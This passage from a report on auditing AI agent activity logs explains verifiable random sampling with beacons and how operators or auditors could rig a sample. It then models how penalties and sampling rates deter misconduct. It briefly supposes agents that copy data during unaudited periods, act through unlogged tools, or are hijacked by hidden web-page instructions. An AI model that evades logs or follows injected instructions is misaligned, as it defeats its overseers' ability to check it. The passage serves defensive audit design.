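Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol called NoCherry that implements these steps. They designed it mainly for private AI benchmarks, whose owners keep the test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are any good. The owner could show them a sample, but has a motive to pick the best questions. The operator of a confidential activity log has the same problem when showing outsiders a sample of its segments.

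The owner first hashes each item together with a salt, a random 32-byte string that is different for each item. Without salts, an outsider could guess an item's contents, hash the guess and look for a match in the published list. Log segments would be especially vulnerable, since a segment in which the agent did nothing is easy to guess. The owner then signs a commitment that lists all the salted hashes, their number, the share to reveal and the name of the audit, and sends it to several independently controlled registration servers. The servers record when the commitment arrived but never see the undisclosed items.

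The sample is picked using a random beacon, a public service that issues random values nobody can predict or choose. NoCherry uses drand, which is run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy and publishes a new value every three seconds. Members can't work out a value early unless a set number of them collude, and even then they can't change it, because each round has only one valid value.

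The servers must all use the same beacon value. If each server took the next value after the commitment arrived, a small network delay could lead two servers to use different values, and the owner could then choose between two samples. NoCherry therefore requires the owner to write the current beacon round, a, into the commitment, and every server uses round a+2. A server rejects any commitment that arrives less than a second before that round is due. Rounds are three seconds apart, so the owner has between two and five seconds to reach all the servers, depending on when in the current round the owner signs. Using round a+1 would leave at most two seconds, and a third of the time it would leave none.

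Once the beacon value is published, anyone can compute the sample. For each item, a standard function turns the beacon value, the hash of the commitment and the item's salted hash into a number, and the sample includes the item if that number falls below a threshold. Another mode selects an exact number of items. Each server issues a signed receipt with the time of arrival, the beacon value and the list of selected items. The owner then reveals those items and their salts, and anyone who holds the receipts can check the whole procedure offline. A selected item that the owner doesn't reveal counts as a failure. Karamuk and colleagues note that auditing standards also count items the auditor can't examine as failures. The procedure takes little computing. For 100,000 items, hashing and committing took 200 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking a receipt took 119 or 239 milliseconds, depending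 on the mode.

Karamuk and colleagues tested whether three servers using the live beacon would agree, with artificial gaps of up to three seconds between the first and last arrival. When each server took the next beacon value after arrival, the servers disagreed in 211 of 420 trials, and in 208 of these they also selected different items. In 630 further trials with the round written into the commitment, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions and never disagreed on the round.

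The researchers caused many of the rejections deliberately by waiting one to six seconds before submitting in 420 of the trials. When they submitted at once and used their own clock to help determine the current round, the servers accepted 97% of submissions. The rate fell to 70% when they relied on a public relay, which often reported an old round as the latest. Even with the better method, 14 of 140 commitments didn't get through to all three servers in time. The agreement follows from the rule itself, so the trials mainly show that the software implements it correctly. All three servers were on a local test setup, so the trials provide little evidence of how often real network delays would cause rejections.

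NoCherry rests on five assumptions. Three are standard in cryptography: nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, nobody can forge a signature, and the function that turns the beacon value into a selection gives results that look random. The fourth is that not enough beacon operators collude to predict the beacon's values. The fifth, which seems the weakest, is that at least one of the servers whose receipts the auditor requires reports arrival times honestly, from a clock accurate to within a second. If the operators of all these servers collude with the owner, they can register a commitment after the draw and record an earlier time, and nobody could tell from the receipts.

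Karamuk and colleagues admit that this last assumption is close to the property they want to prove. An auditor can avoid relying on it by running one of the required servers, but third parties would then have to trust either the auditor or another server. An external timestamping service could also date the commitments, but the protocol doesn't include one yet. The paper sketches its security arguments but doesn't prove them, and nobody has used the protocol's current version in production.

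### Drawing until the sample looks clean

An owner could register the same data several times, with new salts or in a different order, and show only the best result. Each version has a different hash and therefore a different sample. If the audit exposes each attempt independently with probability P, it exposes all g attempts with probability P^g, so the owner escapes with probability 1−P^g. The table extends an example from Karamuk and colleagues with a sample of 100 out of 1,000 items.

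| Hidden attempts (g) | Chance of escape, 10 bad items | Chance of escape, 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.45% |
| 5 | 88% | 2.2% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 8.6% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 36% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

Five attempts at getting a favorable sample are enough to make a fairly good audit nearly useless when the log contains ten bad items. With 50 bad items, the owner needs many more attempts, but that is an obstacle only if somebody counts the attempts or they require a lot of resources.

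An operator can redraw the sample most easily when it comes from the log's own hash. This method needs no beacon, the hash looks random, and anyone can recompute the sample from it, but the operator can do so before publishing anything. If the sample includes a faulty segment, the operator changes something trivial in the last entry, such as a timestamp, and gets a new hash and a new sample. If the weekly log has 100 faulty segments, a fair sample of 50 will almost always include at least one, yet the operator needs only about 220 tries on average to find a sample with none. A computer can make that many tries in less than a second, and nobody else sees the failed ones.

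A much larger sample can make it impractical for the operator to search for a clean sample, one that misses every faulty segment. In a long log with a tenth of its segments faulty, the operator would need about a trillion trillion tries on average to find a clean sample of 526 segments. With a fair draw, 44 checks would catch the same operator with 99% probability. If only one segment is faulty, a larger sample hardly helps. Even when the auditor checks 950 segments out of 1,000, the operator finds a clean sample after 20 tries on average.

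NoCherry also feeds the hash of the commitment into the draw, but it combines the hash with a beacon value that doesn't exist yet, so the owner can't test a version privately. The owner has to register a version to see its sample. The protocol limits registrations by giving each audit a name and having each server accept only one commitment under that name. The name consists of the owner's public key, the title of a series and a number within that series (for a weekly log, perhaps "purchasing agent, week 41"). The auditor fixes the name and the list of required servers in advance, and demands a receipt for the same commitment from every server on the list. As long as at least one of these servers follows the rule, at most one version can collect all the receipts.

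The owner might still try to abandon a draw. The beacon value is public, so the owner can work out the sample before the auditor has received any receipts. If the sample is unfavorable, the owner can claim that a server failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. This excuse is believable because one in ten commitments failed to reach all the servers even in good conditions. The auditor therefore checks what each required server holds under the old name. If any of them holds a commitment with the owner's signature, the auditor audits that commitment, and the owner fails the audit unless they supply every receipt and every selected item.

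This is harsh on an honest owner whose connection drops at the wrong moment. Karamuk and colleagues suggest using a later beacon round to allow more time. That looks like an easy fix for a log that an auditor checks once a week, because waiting ten minutes for the draw instead of a few seconds would make almost no difference.

The name rule doesn't stop an owner from starting again with a different key, and new keys are easy to create, so somebody has to tie each key to a known organisation. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry for video benchmarks that several institutions maintain together. Each institution will get one place in the network, by invitation.

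### Auditors who favour or target someone

The auditor may also want to rig the sample. An auditor who chooses segments freely can skip the ones a friendly operator wants hidden, or look for trouble in the log of an operator it dislikes. Even an honest auditor may be accused of this and has no way to disprove it. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), aims to prevent auditors from biasing their selections "or being accused of it", and to keep the people they audit from knowing the selections in advance. The NIST beacon follows a standard that calls for publishing a signed, time-stamped string of 512 random bits at regular intervals, for example once a minute. The standard also lets users combine several beacons, so they don't have to trust NIST alone.

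An auditor can still rig a draw that uses a public random value if it can decide afterwards how to use that value. *Randomness Beacon Applications* (Brandão, 2021) points out that a publicly auditable draw also needs a precisely specified deterministic process. Suppose an auditor who checks 5% of segments announces only that it will use a beacon value from Monday morning, and can choose among 20 such values without being challenged. If the auditor wants to open a particular segment, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 samples includes it. If the auditor instead wants to protect an operator with ten faulty segments, it is almost certain to find a sample that misses all ten. The announcement should therefore name the exact beacon round and the exact formula for turning its value into segment numbers.

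The auditor may still have good reasons to pick some segments by hand, such as those covering authentication and key generation, which Haeberlen and colleagues recommend checking. This does no harm as long as the auditor announces the rule for choosing them and reports them separately from the random sample. NoCherry labels any items that the owner reveals voluntarily, so the owner can't present them as part of the random sample. However, a verifiable draw doesn't ensure that the auditor judges everyone by the same standard or carries out the checks.

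If no beacon is available, the auditor and the operator can generate a random seed for the sample together. Each chooses a random number and sends the other its hash. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers and combine them into the seed. Neither can steer the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number. The side that reveals second learns the result first and could break off the exchange, so the rules have to treat a refusal to reveal as a failure. This method also can't convince outsiders that the sample is random, because an auditor and operator who are colluding can agree on both numbers beforehand, which they can't do with a beacon.

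### Programs that make random choices

Audits can also reveal too much about the system under audit. Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009), in *CSAR*, consider programs that make random choices. Replay works only if the reference software makes the same choices as the original, so a simple solution is to log the seed from which the program computes its random numbers. But an auditor who has the seed can also compute all future numbers. For example, some internet providers bill customers by sampling their traffic at random, and a customer who has audited the billing program could hold back traffic whenever a sample is due. The program could switch to a new seed after each audit, but then a dishonest operator could try seeds until it found a favourable one.

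CSAR lets auditors check past random numbers without learning future ones. The audited machine and several others first generate a random starting value s₀ together. The audited machine has a function f that anyone can compute but only it can reverse. This function is f(x) = x³ mod n, the remainder when x³ is divided by n. The number n is the product of two large primes that the machine keeps secret, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse f without them.

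Working backwards from s₀, the machine finds the s₁ for which f(s₁) = s₀, then the s₂ for which f(s₂) = s₁, and so on. It hashes these values to get its random numbers. (The full version adds another hashing step at intervals, which the security proof needs.) The log contains each value the program has used so far, and the auditor applies f to each one and checks that the result is the previous value. Only one value can pass this test, so the operator can't influence the sequence. To predict the next random number, the auditor would have to reverse f.

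With CSAR, a server of the time took about 19 microseconds to produce a random number and about 6 to check it, when it computed them in batches of 100. Backes and colleagues simulated a file server that charged its clients by picking stored files at random. After an hour, the server's log was 56.7 MB with CSAR and 56.5 MB without it.

Auditors could choose log segments the same way. The operator couldn't predict which segments were next, and the auditors could prove afterwards that they had followed the agreed sequence. But as Backes and colleagues acknowledge, a dishonest machine can compute its own future numbers. A corrupt auditor could pass them to the operator, so a beacon is safer if the auditor is also under suspicion.

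### When to audit

People can often tell roughly when to expect an inspection, even if it is unannounced. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, find that American nursing homes make less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same pattern. According to their model, making the inspections unpredictable would increase effort by as much as carrying out 10% more of them.

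An audit of a log is less vulnerable to predictable timing, because the auditor examines a record of the past. If the sample covers the whole week, it doesn't matter that the agent knows the audit always takes place on Monday, because misconduct on any day is equally likely to be sampled. A fixed date even has an advantage, since everyone will notice if an audit doesn't happen. Surprise still matters if the auditor examines only the most recent day, if the operator deletes old logs, or if the auditor tests a live system instead of reading its log, as Laws and colleagues did with their registry of AI agents.

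Economic theory also sometimes favours predictable inspections. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that pays for each inspection of a firm, where the published results affect the firm's reputation. The quality of the firm's product changes over time and depends partly on its effort. If the regulator mainly wants the firm to make an effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment however recently it last inspected. If it mainly wants to know the quality, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because it would learn little new soon after an inspection. When both matter, the best policy is to leave each firm alone for a fixed period, inspect some of the firms when that period ends, and inspect the rest at random from then on.

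A quiet period does limited harm in this model because quality persists. A firm that slacks off during that time may well still have low quality at the next inspection. But an AI agent that copies a customer database during a quiet period may behave perfectly afterwards, so later audits also need to include segments from that period.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, gives a different argument for being predictable, using the example of police who want to deter speeding. Suppose the police can watch ten of 100 roads, and the fine is five times what a driver gains by speeding. If drivers don't know which roads the police are watching, the expected fine is only half the gain, so they speed everywhere. If the police announce the ten roads, drivers obey the limit on those. If the police could watch 30 roads and kept them secret, the expected fine would be one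 and a half times the gain, and drivers would obey the limit on all 100. Lazear therefore recommends secrecy when police are plentiful or fines are high, and announcing the roads when police are few.

An auditor with too few reviewers to deter misconduct across a whole log might do better to concentrate its checks, for example by announcing that it will check every payment. But the agent then knows that its other actions won't be checked. Police can concentrate their effort less predictably by varying when they do it. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that short periods of intense surveillance at random times can be part of the best policy.

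Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that predictable inspections are best when an employee's effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Misconduct by an agent seems closer to a breakdown, which favours random checks for anything the log doesn't preserve.

### Events that never reached the log

Even a fair draw can only select from what the operator committed to. If the operator leaves ten faulty segments out of the log before hashing it, no sample can include them. Karamuk and colleagues say that sampling shows the quality of the committed items but not that the owner left nothing out, and that election audits deal with this question in a separate compliance audit. Some omissions are easy to spot. If each segment has to begin in the state where the previous one ended, a missing hour leaves a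 visible gap. But an agent could also act through a tool that doesn't write to the log, and the segments before and after that action would still fit together.

To find such omissions, the auditor has to start from a record that the operator doesn't control. For example, the auditor can draw payments at random from the list kept by the company's bank and look for each one in the agent's log. If the bank lists 400 payments and 20 of them are missing from the log, checking 50 gives the auditor a 94% chance of finding at least one of the missing payments. The same approach works for emails that another company received and for computing time that a cloud provider billed. It doesn't work when the agent's own log is the only place an action would be recorded, as can happen when an agent reads a confidential file on its own company's network.

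## When is a small chance of being caught enough to deter?

An auditor who opens 5% of a log's segments will usually miss a single violation. The operator may still decide not to commit one, because a small chance of a large loss can outweigh a likely gain.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose an outside firm runs a purchasing agent for a company and could steer one order to a supplier that pays the firm a $1,000 kickback. The order occupies one segment of the log. If the auditor finds it, the firm has to hand over the $1,000 and loses a further $19,000 in fines and cancelled business. In general, let G be the gain from a violation that the auditor doesn't catch, and R the penalty on top of losing that gain. If the auditor checks the segment with probability p and recognises every fault, the firm keeps G with probability 1−p and loses R with probability p. Its average outcome is

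(1−p)G − pR.

A risk-neutral party judges a gamble only by this average, so the violation doesn't pay if the average is zero or less. Solving for p gives the deterrence threshold:

p ≥ G/(G+R).

For the kickback, this is 1,000/20,000, or 5%, so the reviewer who checks 50 of the 1,000 segments in a week does just enough.

Some gains cannot be taken back, such as a trade secret the firm has already read. The average outcome is then G − pR and the threshold rises to G/R. With a $19,000 penalty this makes little difference (5.3% instead of 5%), but with small penalties the difference is large. If R is only $500, deterring a firm that has to return the kickback takes a 67% chance of a check. No sampling rate can deter a firm that keeps the kickback, because it comes out $500 ahead even if the auditor checks everything.

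*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the economics behind this calculation. In its notation, f is the whole fine and g is the gain, and a person offends if g > pf. This is the same as the rule above if f includes the surrender of the gain.

Auditors often don't know the gain. Economists usually start from the harm h instead and recommend a fine of h/p, so that the average fine equals the harm. If the harm is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 25%, the fine should be $4,000. This deters everyone who would gain less than the harm they cause and deliberately lets everyone else go ahead, which makes sense for something like double parking. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, questioned whether society values the gains from crimes such as arson. For conduct that the auditor wants to stop altogether, it is safer to put the largest plausible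 gain into the formula.

### Several violations at once

The firm might take k kickbacks in k different segments. Suppose that a single detection makes it hand over all of them and pay R once. It escapes with probability (1−p)^k, so its average outcome is

(1−p)^k × kG − [1−(1−p)^k] × R.

This is zero or less if 1/(1−p)^k ≥ 1 + kG/R. At the deterrence threshold, 1/(1−p) equals 1 + G/R, so the condition becomes

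(1 + G/R)^k ≥ 1 + kG/R.

This always holds, by Bernoulli's inequality, (1+x)^k ≥ 1+kx. For positive x, the inequality is true because multiplying out the left side gives 1+kx plus terms that are never negative. The rate that deters one violation therefore deters any number of them. At a 5% rate, a firm that takes ten kickbacks of $1,000 loses about $1,640 on average.

The result depends on the auditor recovering all the gains. A log makes this easier, because finding one bad segment in the sample can lead the auditor to check all the others. If the firm has to return only the kickbacks that were in the sample, and pays the $19,000 penalty only once, it makes almost $1,900 on average from ten kickbacks. A separate penalty for each kickback found would bring the threshold back to 5%.

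The auditor also has to draw the segments separately. If the auditor instead checks 50 consecutive segments and the firm places its ten kickbacks side by side, the chance of detection is only 6%, and the firm makes about $8,200 on average.

A sampling rate slightly below the threshold can lead to many violations. At a rate of 3%, a single kickback earns the firm $400 on average. The expected profit rises with each additional kickback up to the 14th, when it reaches about $2,540. The firm then stops because it has so much to forfeit that another kickback would lower its expected profit.

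A violator can also make one large gain instead of several small ones. Stigler points out that criminals have a strong incentive to act rarely and take a lot each time, because each further offence raises the chance of conviction. A $10,000 kickback in a single segment has a 5% chance of discovery, and if the penalty is still $19,000, the firm makes $8,550 on average. Bernoulli's inequality doesn't help here because it concerns the number of violations, not their size. To deter the large kickback at the same sampling rate, the penalty has to rise to $190,000.

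### Missed faults and false alarms

Real reviewers overlook some faults and see others that aren't there. Let q be the recognition rate, as before, and let a be the false-alarm rate, the probability that a check of a sound segment wrongly reports a fault. If the firm takes the kickback, its average outcome is now G − pq(G+R). If it stays honest, it still loses R with probability pa, so its average outcome is −paR. Honesty is at least as good if

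p ≥ G / (q(G+R) − aR).

With q = 0.5 and no false alarms, the threshold for the $1,000 kickback doubles from 5% to 10%. A false-alarm rate of 2% raises it to 10.4%. False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce what the firm saves by being honest. Polinsky and Shavell derive the corresponding rule for offenders who keep their gain, in which deterrence is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of the two kinds of error, or q−a in the notation used here. If reviewers flag honest segments as often as dishonest ones, q−a is zero and penalties don't deter dishonesty.

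The recognition rate, q, should also cover what happens after the reviewer reports a fault. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) adds a stage of investigation and prosecution that leads to a fine only some of the time, so the probability of detection has to be multiplied by the probability of a fine. If reviewers recognise 80% of faults but half of their findings fail on appeal, q is 0.4.

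A 2% false-alarm rate hardly changes the threshold, but it would cost an honest firm about $40,000 a week. At a sampling rate of 10.4%, the reviewer checks 104 segments a week and reports about two faults that don't exist, at $19,000 each. Few honest firms would accept such a contract. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in an activity, and that those who do take part may spend too much on precautions to avoid looking guilty. For instance, the operator of a purchasing agent might forbid the agent to use any new supplier.

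The formula also assumes that penalties add up. If the firm pays at most one penalty per week, it will lose the $19,000 in 88% of weeks even if it's honest, so taking the kickback adds little to its expected penalty.

Investigating every flagged segment a second time prevents most of the honest firm's losses from false alarms. Suppose the second investigation clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real faults. The recognition rate falls to 0.45 and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, so the threshold rises slightly, to 11.1%. The honest firm's expected losses drop from about $40,000 a week to about $2,100. The extra work is small because it covers only the few segments that the first reviewer flagged.

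### Rare checks with heavy penalties

Either frequent checks or heavy penalties can meet the threshold, but heavy penalties take much less of the auditor's time. The table shows this for the $1,000 kickback, assuming perfect checks that take ten minutes each.

| Penalty (R) | Threshold | Checks per week | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | 500 | 83 hours |
| $19,000 | 5% | 50 | 8 hours |
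| $99,000 | 1% | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| $999,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 minutes |

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), argued that if offenders are risk neutral, a government can halve the probability of conviction and double the fine without changing the number of offences. The harm and the average punishment per offence stay the same, but the police and the courts cost less. The government can repeat this step, so the cheapest policy is to bring the probability as close to zero as possible and make the fine enormous. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of replacing a $4,000 fine and a 25% chance of detection with a $10,000 fine and a 10% chance, which keeps the expected fine at $1,000.

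Becker thought the saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders. Modern penalties are often far too light to deter people at today's low detection rates. Polinsky and Shavell report that the US tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995 and usually charged a penalty of 20% on top of the unpaid tax. That makes R = 0.2G, so the threshold is 83%. They say one would therefore expect substantial tax avoidance, but also stress that guilt and other people's disapproval keep many people from doing wrong. In the formula, guilt lowers G and disapproval raises R.

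If Becker's argument held without limits, auditors could deter misconduct by checking one segment a year and threatening a ruinous penalty. All the complications below raise the sampling rate an auditor needs, except risk aversion, which lowers it.

### Penalties that the violator can't pay

Whatever the contract says, a fine can't take more than the firm owns. If a firm would gain G from a violation and can lose at most W beyond that gain, the lowest sampling rate that deters it is G/(G+W). For a firm that could gain $1,000 from a kickback and has $4,000 to lose, the rate is 20%. For a firm that could gain $100,000 and has $25,000 to lose, it is 80%.

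The auditor can try to raise W, for example by asking the firm for a deposit before work begins. When an employee or subcontractor can't pay, Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining the employer, which usually has more money and will then have a reason to control the people working for it. Prison can add to the penalty once fines have used up a person's wealth, but it costs society much more than a fine.

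Penalising a dangerous act before it does harm can also make the fine small enough to pay. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a company stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If detection is certain, the state can deter this with a $10 million fine after a rupture or a $1 million fine for using the tank. A company worth $2 million can pay only the smaller fine. Log audits suit this approach because they can reveal that an agent ran an untested script on a live database even if nothing broke.

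### Attitudes to risk

Most people dislike a small chance of a very large loss more than the average suggests. To allow for this, let U(x) stand for how much the violator values having x dollars, and let w be its present wealth. The threshold becomes

p ≥ [U(w+G) − U(w)] / [U(w+G) − U(w−R)].

For a risk-averse violator, each additional dollar adds less to U than the one before, so the threshold is lower than G/(G+R). If U is the square root of wealth and the firm owns $20,000, a rate of 3.1% is enough to deter the $1,000 kickback. However, Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine for risk-averse offenders is generally below the maximum, because an enormous fine puts a heavy burden of risk on everyone who might have to pay it. Reviewers make mistakes, so this includes honest people, who often far outnumber the violators.

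For some penalties, a tenfold increase hurts less than ten times as much. The first year in prison may hurt more than the tenth, since much of the disgrace comes from having been there at all. Similarly, if an audit finding costs a firm $90,000 in lost reputation and $10,000 in fines, a tenfold fine raises the total only to $190,000, so the auditor can't cut the sampling rate to a tenth without losing most of the deterrence. Becker himself cites research on seven kinds of serious crime in which offenders usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment.

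### Violators who misjudge the odds

Deterrence depends on the chance of detection that people believe they face. A firm that thinks a 5% sampling rate is 2% will expect to make $600 from the kickback. Polinsky and Shavell point out that beliefs can also lag behind changes in enforcement. If an agency raises the probability of detection from 10% to 15% and people take a year to notice, it pays for a year of extra enforcement with little effect. People may also fail to distinguish between very small probabilities. If they treat everything below 1% as though it were 1%, raising the probability from 0.5% to 1% adds no deterrence.

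This makes the bottom rows of the table above less attractive. A firm might ignore a 0.1% chance of being caught, and then even a $999,000 penalty wouldn't deter it. An auditor can reduce the problem by publishing the sampling rate and drawing the sample from a random beacon, so the firm can verify how many segments the auditor selects each week.

### Efforts to avoid detection

The larger the penalty, the more it is worth spending to avoid detection. Suppose the firm can spend an amount C on disguising the kickback, for example with a plausible exchange of emails about the supplier's quality, and this lowers the recognition rate to q′. The auditor then needs a sampling rate of

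p ≥ (G−C) / (q′(G+R)).

If the disguise costs $200 and cuts the recognition rate from 100% to 10%, the threshold rises from 5% to 40%. To keep the sampling rate at 5%, the auditor would have to raise the penalty from $19,000 to $159,000.

In Polinsky and Shavell's 1990 paper, a higher fine leads offenders to do more to avoid being caught, which lowers the probability of detection. Raising the fine can therefore reduce the expected fine. If doubling the fine leads offenders to hide so well that the probability of detection falls by two thirds, the expected fine drops by a third. It may be better to make hiding harder or to penalise it directly, as auditors do when they count a missing log segment as a fault.

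Raising R can lower q, because the people who impose penalties can also respond to their size. Juries may be less willing to convict if the sentence is very harsh, and a reviewer who knows that a finding will bankrupt a firm may want to be more certain before reporting it.

### Equal penalties for small and large wrongs

Someone who has decided to break a rule still has to choose how much harm to do. Stigler observes that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Economists call the effect of penalties on this choice marginal deterrence.

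Suppose the firm can take either a small kickback G₁ or a large one G₂, with penalties R₁ and R₂ and the same chance of a check. It prefers the small one if

R₂ − R₁ ≥ (G₂ − G₁) × (1−p)/p.

At a 5% sampling rate, the penalty has to rise by $19 for every additional dollar of gain to remain a deterrent. A penalty set at 19 times the gain does this automatically, but only until it reaches the most that the firm can pay. Beyond that point, the auditor has to either sample more of the logs or accept that larger gains won't be deterred.

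Suppose the firm can lose at most $38,000 and can choose between kickbacks of $2,000 and $3,000. If both carry the full penalty, the smaller kickback earns nothing on average and the larger one earns $950, so the firm takes the larger one. If the penalty for the smaller kickback were below $19,000, the firm would prefer that one. But a firm that could only take $2,000, and would have stayed honest under the full penalty, would now take it. Polinsky and Shavell model two harmful acts and find that it is best to lower the penalty for the lesser one somewhat, even though more people then commit it.

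The auditor could instead make the larger kickback riskier by checking large orders more often, if it can tell which segments contain them. In a purely random sample, every act is equally likely to be checked. Polinsky and Shavell call this general enforcement and compare it to a police officer at the roadside, who sees litterers as well as speeders. They conclude that under general enforcement, penalties should increase with harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful acts. A contract that shuts down an agent for any violation doesn't follow this advice, because it punishes small violations as severely as large ones.

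### Covert adversaries in cryptography

Cryptographers use the same reasoning to reduce the computation some protocols need. In secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a result from their private data without showing the data to each other. For example, two hospitals could count the patients they have in common without exchanging patient lists. Protocols that withstand any kind of cheating need far more computation than those that are safe only if everyone follows the rules.

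*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell 2009, first presented in 2007) proposes an intermediate level of security against parties who would cheat if they could get away with it but don't want to be found out, such as companies and governments that fear for their reputation. A protocol with this level of security guarantees that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor, which the designers can set. An attempt that goes undetected may succeed completely, and the cheater may learn all of the other side's data.

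In one version of the paper's definition, a cheater sees the other party's data even if the honest parties detect the cheating, while in a stronger version a detected cheater learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare this to bank robbery, where the threat of arrest deters robbers less if they can keep the money. With ε = 1/2, the weaker version deters a risk-neutral party only if R is at least twice G, while in the stronger version R need only equal G.

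Their protocol works by spot checks. One party encodes the computation as an encrypted circuit, which the other party then runs. A dishonest sender could build a circuit that computes something else, such as a copy of the receiver's data. The sender therefore has to supply ℓ circuits, and the receiver picks all but one at random and has them opened for inspection. The receiver runs the remaining one, which has to stay closed because opening it would reveal the sender's data. If one circuit is bad, it escapes inspection with probability 1/ℓ. To guard against a different trick, the protocol also splits each bit of the receiver's input into m random pieces. The deterrence factor is

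ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

With ℓ = m = 3, the chance of being caught is exactly 1/2. Raising it to about 9/10 takes ten circuits and ten pieces, so roughly three times the work cuts the chance of escape from 1/2 to about 1/10. The paper also cites a protocol of the time that withstood all cheating. The data it sent grew in proportion to a security parameter of at least 680, though its designers thought 160 might be enough.

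Aumann and Lindell prove that cheating is detected with probability at least ε, however the cheater behaves, if standard cryptographic building blocks are secure. They don't prove that this will deter anyone, which depends on G and R. Those lie outside the protocol and depend in particular on whether the victim can convince anyone else. If nobody believes the accusation, the cheater loses only one partner. Later versions of covert security therefore let outsiders verify that the accused party cheated. The signed statements in a tamper-evident log serve the same purpose.

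### Paying for outsourced computation

The threshold takes a slightly different form when a customer pays contractors to run computations. Here the gain is the cost of the work that a contractor avoids by making up an answer. Suppose a job pays w and costs the contractor c to do properly. The customer repeats the job with probability p, and if the answer was wrong, withholds the payment and collects a fine F. A contractor who guesses will be right with probability s. Honest work pays at least as well as guessing if

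p ≥ c / ((1−s)(w+F)).

Refusing to pay for bad work is a weak deterrent, especially if the contractor's profit margin is small. If a job pays $1.20, costs the contractor $1.00 to do and has an answer that is practically impossible to guess, the customer has to repeat 83% of jobs to deter cheating when there is no fine. For a yes-or-no question, where half of all guesses are right, even repeating every job wouldn't be enough. A fine of $18.80 lowers the required rate for yes-or-no questions to 10%.

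The customer can also give the same job to two contractors and compare their answers, and then only needs to do the computation if the answers differ. But if both contractors always answer "no", their answers agree and neither gets caught. In *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, Belenkiy and colleagues (2008) analyse both random double-checking and duplicate hiring, assuming the customer can pay rewards and collect fines through a credit system. They show how to set the rewards and fines so that a rational contractor does best by working honestly, and propose a bounty for contractors who expose a cheat. A contractor who does the work can expose one who always answers "no" only when the true answer is "yes", so the bounty must exceed the cost of a job divided by the share of jobs whose true answer is "yes". If a job costs $1.00 and half the true answers are "yes", a bounty above $2.00 means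 each of the two contractors would earn more by doing the work than by continuing to answer "no".

### Faults that no penalty can prevent

These formulas assume that someone weighs the penalty before acting. A higher fine won't make a bug less likely to occur in software that is already running, but it can influence the people who wrote or deployed the software. Polinsky and Shavell show that if the expected fine equals the harm, a party will take precautions as long as they prevent more harm than they cost. The prospect of an audit can therefore lead a firm to test its agent more thoroughly, though some bugs will remain. R in these formulas is a loss to the firm or person responsible for an AI agent. Whether the prospect of punishment affects the model's own behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

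If an attacker hijacks an agent, for example with hidden instructions on a web page, the operator may lose its contract, but the attacker loses at most the gain. R is then 0 and the threshold is 100%. If the attacker can keep the gain even when caught, no sampling rate is enough to deter it. The same is true of a firm that is about to go bankrupt and of anyone who already faces the maximum penalty for an earlier violation.

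In these cases, the auditor has to find the source of the harm and stop it. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation when they discuss imprisonment. They conclude that the state should detain a person it can't deter for as long as the harm the person would do exceeds the cost of detention, regardless of how likely the arrest was. By the same logic, a company should keep a faulty agent switched off until the harm it is likely to do is smaller than the value of its work.

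The sampling rate affects faults like these differently. Suppose a fault does $1,000 of harm each time it occurs and recurs until the auditor notices it. With perfect checks, the auditor notices it after an average of 20 occurrences at a 5% sampling rate and 10 at a 10% rate, so doubling the rate prevents an average of $10,000 of harm. The same increase has no effect on the firm that is considering a $1,000 kickback and faces a $19,000 penalty, because 5% already deters it. Going from 3% to 5% prevents all of the firm's kickbacks, but it only shortens the average run of faults from 33 to 20. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of problem to expect should treat the deterrence threshold as a minimum and decide how much more to check based on the harm that undeterred faults would do.

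The operator sometimes finds a fault before the auditor does, and a lower penalty for operators who report their own faults can speed up repairs. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection, which costs a violator $100 on average. If the fine is $99 for violators who report themselves, they will do so, and deterrence barely falls. A firm that finds a bug in its purchasing agent then has a reason to tell the company straight away, though this doesn't help with faults the firm hasn't noticed.

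## Will the auditor keep checking when audits rarely find anything?

A deterrence threshold only works if the auditor really checks at that rate. But if the threat succeeds, the checks find nothing, and after a year of clean results the auditor has a reason to stop. The early economic theory of audits avoided this problem by assuming a binding audit policy, which the auditor announces in advance and can't quietly abandon.

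### Paying to find out the truth

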